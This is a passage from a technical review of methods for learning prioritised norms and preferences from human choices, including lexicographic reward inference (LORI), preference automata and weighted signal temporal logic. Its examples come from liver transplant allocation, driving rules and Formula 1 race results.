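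Raising β doesn't solve this. For the model to avoid dirt 99.3% of the time, β would have to be about 201,000. The model would then give a careless injury a probability of e^(−200,000), and one such lapse in the recordings would force the fit to cut the weight on injury. People can be about equally reliable on many of their norms, following each 99 times in 100. A single β can't describe them because it makes reliability rise with a norm's importance.

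Choosing other weights doesn't solve the problem either. In the phone scenario, the robot accepts permanent dirt, at a cost of 100, to avoid one step of damage. Suppose an observer wants the model to make that choice 99.3% of the time and also to avoid one extra step of dirt 99.3% of the time. Each requires the weighted costs of the two options, multiplied by β, to differ by 5. The normalised weight on dirt must then be at least 5/β and the weight on damage at least 505/β. Because the weights can't add up to more than one, β must be at least 510, even with no other norms on the list. At β = 150, no weights produce both choice rates, so the algorithm has to misrepresent one of them.

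### Separate noise and tolerance for each level

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, built a model that removes this restriction. Their method, LORI, represents a decision-maker by several reward functions in order of priority. Each level i has its own noise parameter αᵢ, which plays the part of β, and its own tolerance εᵢ, the difference that the decision-maker considers significant. The probability that option x is significantly better than option y on level i is

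P(x ≻ᵢ y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ))).

The probability that y is significantly better has the same form with x and y exchanged, and whatever remains is the probability of a tie on that level, P(x ≡ᵢ y). The decision-maker goes down the levels until one of them settles the matter:

P(x ≻ y) = Σᵢ P(x ≻ᵢ y) · Πⱼ P(x ≡ⱼ y), where j runs over the levels above i.

To apply this to norms, one can set each reward to minus the violation cost. If damage is the top level and dirt the lower one, with α = 10 and ε = 0.5 for both, the modelled demonstrator chooses 100 steps of dirt over one step of damage 99.3% of the time. Given a choice between one more step of dirt and none, with no damage either way, they avoid the dirt 98.7% of the time. One set of parameters now reproduces both habits. Lowering α to 1 for dirt describes someone careless about cleaning, who avoids the extra step of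 dirt only 62% of the time. This change has almost no effect on the choice between damage and dirt.

LORI learns from recorded preferences between pairs of options. The likelihood is the product of P(x ≻ y) over these comparisons, and because it is differentiable, gradient descent can fit the rewards and tolerances together. Gradient descent can also learn the priority order without a separate search, because each level's reward can be a weighted mixture of all the criteria. Gradually changing the weights can move need to the top level and benefit to the bottom, or the reverse.

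Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on simulated cancer patients. The true priorities were to keep the average white blood cell count at five or more and, only then, to shrink the tumour. After training on 1,000 comparisons between treatment histories, LORI predicted 92.4% of another 1,000 correctly, against 89.1% for a method with one reward function trained on the same comparisons. The margin is small given that LORI's accuracy varied by 2.7 points over five runs and the data came from LORI's own model with known noise. When the simulated preferences came from a single reward, the two methods did equally well (96.9% and 97.0%), so LORI's extra priority level did not reduce its accuracy.

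In another simulation, the decision-maker had ten reward functions in strict order of priority, and LORI inferred its preferences from 10,000 comparisons using between one and ten levels. The error stopped falling at seven levels. Lower levels matter only when every level above them ties, so the data contained almost no information about the last three. Observations of a driver with 12 ranked rules would probably also reveal little about the lowest-ranked ones.

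In the other application, Hüyük and colleagues used real decisions from liver transplant records in the United States, with 4,070 patients on the waiting list in 2019 and 3,942 available organs. They considered two criteria: benefit, the number of days a transplant would add to a patient's life, and need, which reflected how soon the patient would die without one. The single-reward method found a constant exchange rate, with one day of need worth about 1.6 days of benefit. LORI ranked need above benefit, with a tolerance of about 64 days of need.

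They conclude that no benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days, which guarantees the organ to the needier patient. But under their own parameters, with α fixed at 1, a 65-day difference gives the needier patient a probability of just over one half of receiving the organ if the other patient would benefit far more. That probability reaches 90% at a difference of about 222 days and 99% at about 395. The fitted model formally has a strict priority order, but it is so noisy that it behaves like a gradual trade-off over most of a year.

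Hüyük and colleagues point out that the result matches American practice, where organs are offered to patients in order of a score for how sick they are, and clinicians may then refuse an offer in the hope of a more beneficial one. This supports the ranking, but it also means that the strict order may come from the procedure, without any one person ranking need above benefit.

### What LORI would need to learn from demonstrations

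The liver study already turns behaviour into preferences by counting each allocation as a preference for the chosen patient over everyone else who was waiting. This gave 2,450,718 comparisons, about 622 for each organ, but each organ involved only one decision. Treating the comparisons as independent would make the fit look more certain than it should. A likelihood that models each decision as one choice from the whole set of patients would avoid this.

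The waiting list also shows the observer exactly which options the decision-maker passed over. A recording of a car contains only the route the driver took, so the observer would have to generate the others, for example with a planner, and the result would depend on which ones it produced. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the options are actions whose expected violation costs depend on what the demonstrator would do afterwards. That in turn depends on the priority order the observer is trying to infer, so the planner has to run separately for each candidate order. Four norms have 24 possible orders, which is manageable.

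Demonstrators also have to act when they have no preference. For the careless cleaner above, the model assigns a 19% probability to a tie at both levels. Comparisons can omit ties, but in a recording the robot either vacuums or it doesn't. The simplest fix is to split the tie probability equally between the options.

Tolerance creates a deeper conflict with planning. Suppose a driver ranks lane keeping above delay but ignores differences of less than one second over the line. Route A spends 1.2 seconds over the line with no delay, route B spends 0.6 seconds with a two-minute delay, and route C stays in lane with a four-minute delay. The driver prefers A to B and B to C, because the times over the line differ by only 0.6 seconds and the delay is shorter, but prefers C to A, because those times differ by 1.2 seconds. No route is best, so the assumption that the driver picks the best one cannot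 apply.

Hüyük and colleagues present such a cycle as evidence that some preferences need more than one reward function. With their printed parameters (α = ε = 1), two of the three preferences have a probability of 0.48, which is below the one half they claim but above the 0.42 for the opposite preference. At α = 10 the cycle is clear. The 2026 planner can't produce a cycle, because it rounds each route's cost to an interval before comparing routes. The drawback is that 0.9 and 1.1 seconds may fall in different intervals while 0.1 and 0.9 count as equal. An observer who wants to keep the planning assumption would do better with intervals, and could fit the interval boundaries the way LORI fits its tolerances.

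### Searching over orders

When the violation costs are known and the demonstrator makes no errors, a strict order is easy to recover. The procedure compares each recorded choice with its rejected alternative and finds a rule on which the chosen option is never worse. It ranks that rule next, starting from the top, discards the comparisons the rule decides, and repeats with the remaining rules and comparisons. If any order fits all the choices, its highest remaining rule qualifies, so the procedure can always find a next rule.

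For example, suppose a driver crosses the line to keep clear of a parked van, and later stays behind a slow tractor instead of crossing to overtake. The lane rule can't rank first, because the driver broke it for the van. The rule against delay can't either, because the driver accepted delay behind the tractor. Clearance must therefore rank first, followed by lane keeping and then avoiding delay. Two choices are enough to order the three rules, whereas a wide range of weights would fit the same choices. This difference comes entirely from assuming that the driver never breaks a higher-priority rule to better satisfy lower ones.

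A single mistake can leave the procedure with no rule that qualifies. The observer then has to find the order that best explains the choices, and 12 rules have 479,001,600 possible orders. One could start from a plausible order and swap pairs of rules as long as each swap improves the fit, but this search may stop at an order that only a larger rearrangement would improve.

Scoring behaviour with weights derived from the order takes less computation. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving software with 19 formal driving objectives, describes a score in which each broken rule adds 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules that rank below it. In a rulebook with collisions at the top, one rule beneath them and two rules at the bottom that are not ranked against each other, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. These weights respect every ranking in the rulebook because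 each rule outweighs all the rules below it combined.

The score also ranks some rules that the rulebook leaves unranked relative to each other. If lane keeping and clearance are two such rules, and lane keeping ranks above three comfort rules while clearance ranks above none, their weights are 8 and 1. An observer who used this score to judge drivers would count every driver who puts clearance first as mistaken. Chang and colleagues report that their rules and rulebooks agree well with human preferences between trajectories in a public dataset. This is evidence about how people judge driving, which may differ from how they drive.

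Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, learn the goals and their order together. They represent preferences with a preference automaton, a finite automaton whose states have partially ordered ranks. To compare two sequences of events, one runs both through the automaton and compares the ranks of their final states. In their example, a robot bee pollinates a garden. Its supervisor most wants tulips pollinated first and then another flower, and least wants no flowers pollinated, or only daisies or orchids. Two outcomes in between, "only tulips" and "two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids", are incomparable.

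The learner receives pairs of sequences labelled "better", "indifferent" or "incomparable". It groups sequences that the labels imply are indifferent and works out the order between groups. It then builds a tree with one state for every sequence prefix and merges states one pair at a time, undoing any merge that gives one state two ranks. In a small example with two symbols, merging reduces 15 states to four, which track whether each symbol has occurred an odd or even number of times.

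Deciding whether any automaton with at most k states fits a given set of comparisons is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Rahmani and Fu prove that their merging procedure still finds the smallest correct automaton if the comparisons meet certain conditions. These include that the compared sequences use every transition of the true automaton and that the comparisons reveal every difference between its states.

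The proof also assumes correct labels, and a single false "indifferent" would merge two groups. Recorded behaviour can't supply the label "incomparable", because a person who finds two options incomparable still has to choose one. A finite automaton has finitely many ranks, so it can't rank violations by a step count that has no upper limit. It could represent a strict order over norms if violation costs were rounded into intervals, as in the 2026 planner. An observer with a cooperative demonstrator could ask for the comparisons directly.

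## Weighted temporal logic fitted to Formula 1 driving

Comparisons are also the main data for weighted signal temporal logic, which attaches weights to the parts of a formula instead of to violation penalties. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta introduced it in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) for designers who want a controller to treat some parts of a specification as more important than others. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025), Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay learn the weights from comparisons, rankings or demonstrations, and apply the method to Formula 1 races.

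### Weights inside the robustness value

The ordinary robustness of "rule 1 and rule 2" is the smaller of the two margins. The weighted version multiplies each margin by a positive weight first:

r(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) = min(w₁·r(φ₁), w₂·r(φ₂)).

"Or" takes the larger of the weighted margins. "Always" and "eventually" do the same over time, with a separate weight for each time step.

A sum of weighted violations counts every broken norm, but the score of a weighted "and" in this logic depends only on its worst weighted part. With equal weights, a driver who is 0.3 m over the line and 0.2 m too close to a parked van scores −0.3, the same as a driver who is 0.3 m over the line and keeps the right distance. The scores differ only if the clearance weight is more than 1.5 times the lane weight, and then the clearance rule alone determines the first driver's score. Weights on a plain "and" therefore can't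 reproduce a strict order in which a lower-priority rule breaks ties on a higher-priority one.

Robustness also ranks behaviours that keep every rule, all of which have a violation cost of zero. The weights can therefore be learned from everyday driving, but increasing a rule's weight has opposite effects depending on whether the rule is kept or broken. In the table, the lane margin is the distance to the line, and the clearance margin is the gap to a parked van minus the required metre.

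| Road | Options (lane margin, clearance margin) | Better option, equal weights | Better option, lane weight 3 and clearance weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide enough to keep both rules | Near the line (0.2, 0.6) or in the middle (0.4, 0.4) | Middle (0.4 against 0.2) | Near the line (0.6 against 0.4) |
| Too narrow for both | Cross the line (−0.2, 0.1) or squeeze past (0.2, −0.3) | Cross (−0.2 against −0.3) | Squeeze (−0.3 against −0.6) |

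Tripling the lane weight makes the car drive closer to the line when it can keep both rules, because a larger weight inflates a positive margin and so makes the lane rule less likely to set the score. It also makes the car less likely to cross the line when it can't keep both. If the weights were fitted to routes that keep both rules, a driver who likes to stay well away from the line would get a low lane weight, which would predict that they cross the line readily when the rules conflict.

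The original version avoids this reversal. Mehdipour and colleagues scale the weights to sum to one, then multiply a broken rule's margin by its weight and a kept rule's margin by one minus its weight. With lane and clearance weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the car keeps to the middle of the wide road and squeezes past on the narrow one. In their own example of a conflict, a car must reach its destination within seven steps, either by driving through a blocked area or by leaving its lane. Each route breaks one rule by the same margin, so giving more weight to avoiding the blocked area makes leaving the lane the better choice.

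The 2025 method uses the plain product. Weights learned from rule-keeping behaviour show which margins a person guards, but not which rule the person would break first. A small weight means that the person guards that margin closely.

### What the safety guarantee covers

Because the weights are positive, they can't change the sign of a margin. A behaviour that satisfies the whole formula with room to spare always has a positive score and one that violates it always has a negative score, so the learned score can never rank a rule-breaking drive above a rule-keeping one.

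Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues proved this in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) and tested an earlier version of the method with eight people. Each person compared 100 pairs of legal simulated drives, 50 up to a stop sign and 50 at a pedestrian crossing. The learned weights predicted 77.0% of held-out choices at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing, slightly more than either of two standard preference-learning methods. For one participant, the researchers then paired legal stops with illegal ones. The standard methods, trained only on legal drives, chose the legal stop 40% and 31% of the time. Weighted STL chose it every time, as the proof guarantees.

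This guarantee is useful for controlling a car, but it is a strong assumption about a person. The 2023 paper mentions drivers who sometimes prefer a rolling stop to a full one. No weights can represent that preference, so the method counts the comparison as an error and fits the others. In a norm conflict every available behaviour has a negative score, so the guarantee doesn't affect which rule the car breaks. Karagulle and colleagues also cite research finding that people tend to want an autonomous car to drive differently from how they drive themselves, so people's comparisons may not reveal their own priorities at the wheel.

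### Turning the fit into a linear program

Given comparisons, the method looks for the weights that put the most pairs in the right order. It splits a ranking of n items into n(n−1)/2 pairs. The search is difficult because the weights of nested operators multiply one another inside minimums and maximums. The 2023 version used random sampling or gradient descent, neither of which is guaranteed to find the best weights.

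In 2025, Karagulle and colleagues solved this in two steps. The first, structural pruning, removes parts of the formula that can't affect the score. Suppose the rule is "at some time from step 3 to step 5, the signal is between 0 and 5". If the signal's values at those steps are −1, 4 and 2, the margins are −1, 1 and 2. "Eventually" takes the largest margin, and no positive weights could make step 3's negative margin the largest, so the method drops step 3. After pruning, all the remaining margins have the same sign as the score.

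The second step takes logarithms, which turn products into sums and preserve order, so the method can solve for the logarithm of each weight. For broken rules, it uses the logarithms of the absolute values and swaps minimum and maximum. The constraints are then linear, with yes-or-no variables marking which part sets each minimum or maximum. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which a solver can in principle solve to a proven optimum.

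### What the objective for demonstrations leaves out

Demonstrations come without rejected alternatives. For these, the 2025 paper proposes maximising the total weighted robustness of the recorded trajectories σᵢ, with every weight between a lower and an upper bound:

maximise Σ r(σᵢ, φ_w).

Karagulle and colleagues want a score that is "independent of a specific agent or environment", so their objective has no term for what else the driver could have done. A trajectory likelihood would include those alternatives in its normalising sum.

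If the demonstrations keep every rule, raising a weight never lowers their scores, so setting every weight to its upper bound is optimal however else the person drove. If a demonstration breaks only the lane rule, the optimal lane weight is its lower bound, whether the driver crossed to save two seconds or because the road was closed.

Suppose a driver on the wide road passes the van near the line, with margins of 0.2 and 0.6, although the middle route was available. On a second street, roadworks leave only one route, with margins of 0.9 and 0.3. The weights can't exceed 1. The last column gives the probability of the driver's choice on the wide road under a Boltzmann rule with β = 10 and the weighted robustness as the score.

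| Lane weight, clearance weight | Route taken on wide road | Middle route | Only route on second street | Total for demonstrations | Probability of route taken on wide road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 1, 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 66% |

The demonstration objective picks equal weights, under which the driver took the worse route. If the driver made the same choice ten times, the likelihood of the second pair of weights would be about 27 million times higher. The second street has no effect on the likelihood, because a driver with one route takes it under any weights, but it pushes the demonstration objective toward a higher clearance weight. Requiring the weights to sum to one doesn't help, because the best total then comes from a lane weight of 0.25 and a clearance weight of 0.75, which again score the middle route higher.

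The comparison-based version avoids this error if someone supplies the right pair of routes. Preferring the route near the line to the one in the middle implies that the clearance weight is less than half the lane weight, which rules out equal weights. Every ratio below one half fits equally well, so the method returns one of many possible answers. As with LORI, though, recorded drives don't include the rejected route, so an observer would have to generate it.

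The reduction to a linear program is also less well suited to learning from demonstrations. After taking logarithms, a sum of scores is no longer linear in the variables, so the program would need a different objective, such as the sum of the logarithms. For demonstrations that keep the rules, setting all weights to the upper bound would still be optimal. Neither of the paper's experiments uses demonstrations.

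### A simulated robot and the Monza races

In the first experiment, a simulated robot must visit one of two regions within ten seconds and reach a third in the next ten, while staying in bounds and avoiding an unsafe area. Karagulle and colleagues generated ten trajectories from random weights and grouped them into five pairs. They made three sets of preferences over these pairs: an original set, a copy with one preference reversed, and a copy with all five reversed. The weights learned from each set led to visibly different routes. But the formula has more than 60 weights, one for each time step of each temporal operator, and five comparisons leave most of them undetermined. Some of the difference between the routes may therefore depend on which of many equally good solutions the solver returned.

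The second experiment trains on the finishing orders of the Monza Grand Prix in 2021, 2022 and 2024 and predicts the order in 2025. It leaves out 2023 because a problem at the start shortened the race. The data are lap-by-lap records, scaled to between 0 and 1 within each year. The formula joins five parts with "and".

| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Completion | At some point, the share of laps completed is at least 0 |
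| Grid | The car is 20th or better at the start |
| Gap | The time gap to the car in front is always at most 20 seconds |
| Lap times | Except under a safety car or yellow flag, every lap takes at most 150 seconds, after corrections for fuel and pit stops |
| Pit stops | On some lap, if the car stops, the stop takes at most 30 seconds |

Drivers don't choose between these conditions as they would between conflicting norms. Every car satisfies the completion and grid conditions, which only contribute margins to the score. A car that starts 20th has a grid margin of zero, so the formula, read literally, gives it a score of zero or less under any weights. The pit condition also holds on any lap without a stop, and "eventually" requires only one such lap, so a car's stops affect this part mainly when they fall on a heavily weighted lap.

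The solver started from the best of 10,000 random sets of weights and ran for up to four hours, so it wasn't guaranteed to find the optimum. The baseline was random sampling of weights for the same formula, in 1,000 runs of 1,000 sets each.

| Share of pairs in the right order, 2025 race | Random sampling (mean ± standard deviation) | Linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Only cars that finished | 84.8% ± 1.3 | 84.97% |
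| All cars | 76.6% ± 9.7 | 81.05% |

With only finishers included, the difference is less than one pair of cars. With all cars included, it is about four and a half points, which is less than half the baseline's standard deviation. The solver also had a better starting point and more computing time than the baseline. Without a comparison to a prediction from the starting grid alone, it isn't clear how much the other parts of the formula contribute.

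The order of importance depends on which cars are in the data. With only finishers included, grid position mattered most, followed by lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car in front and completion. With all cars included, lap times came first and completion second. The order also needs care to interpret, because when parts of the formula are joined by "and", a smaller weight makes a satisfied part more likely to decide the score.

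Above all, the comparisons are between cars rather than between options open to one driver. A driver who finished eighth did not choose eighth place over first, so the weights may show which features of a race go with a good result, but not what any driver prioritized. Karagulle and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept rather than a source of insights about Formula 1.

### Which rankings the weights can produce

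*Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) examines which rankings of a set of behaviours a formula can produce when only its weights change. Whatever the weights, behaviours with positive scores rank above those with negative scores, and those with a score of zero tie. So with three rule-keeping and three rule-breaking routes, changing the weights can produce at most 36 of the 720 possible rankings.

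Zero scores can be common. For example, a stop sign requires a speed of exactly zero, and no car can go slower than that, so every legal stop scores at most zero. The 2023 study replaced the speed condition with a yes-or-no signal worth plus or minus infinity, so that other parts of the formula could rank the legal stops.

Weights also can't produce every ranking of rule-keeping behaviours. The 2026 paper considers two rules joined by "and", and four behaviours with margins of (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). Changing the weights produces only six of the 24 rankings. The paper lists seven, but two are impossible with these margins and one possible ranking is missing. No weights put the first and last behaviours in the top two places, so the formula can't describe someone who would rather satisfy either rule by a wide margin than both by a moderate one.

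Writing the same formula twice, joined by "or", makes all 24 rankings possible, because each copy has its own weights and the better copy sets the score. Joining the copies with "and" adds no rankings to those the single formula allows. All three versions are logically equivalent, so whether a person's preferences fit the model can depend on how the researcher wrote the rule. Once a rule appears twice, it also no longer has a single weight that could express its importance.

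Karagulle and colleagues also applied their test to the robot task and 12 trajectories. The test couldn't confirm that every ranking was possible, but this doesn't prove that some are impossible, because the test checks a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. They found that the formula can produce every ranking of some set of 45 signals, but those signals need not be movements the robot could make.

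A good fit is also less informative when the formula is more expressive. If a formula can produce every ranking of the observed routes, it can match any driver's preferences with some choice of weights, even if the driver answered at random. The Monza formula has more than 200 weights, most of them for individual laps, and the three training races provide at most 570 pairs of cars. Its accuracy on the 2025 race is therefore better evidence than its fit to the earlier races.
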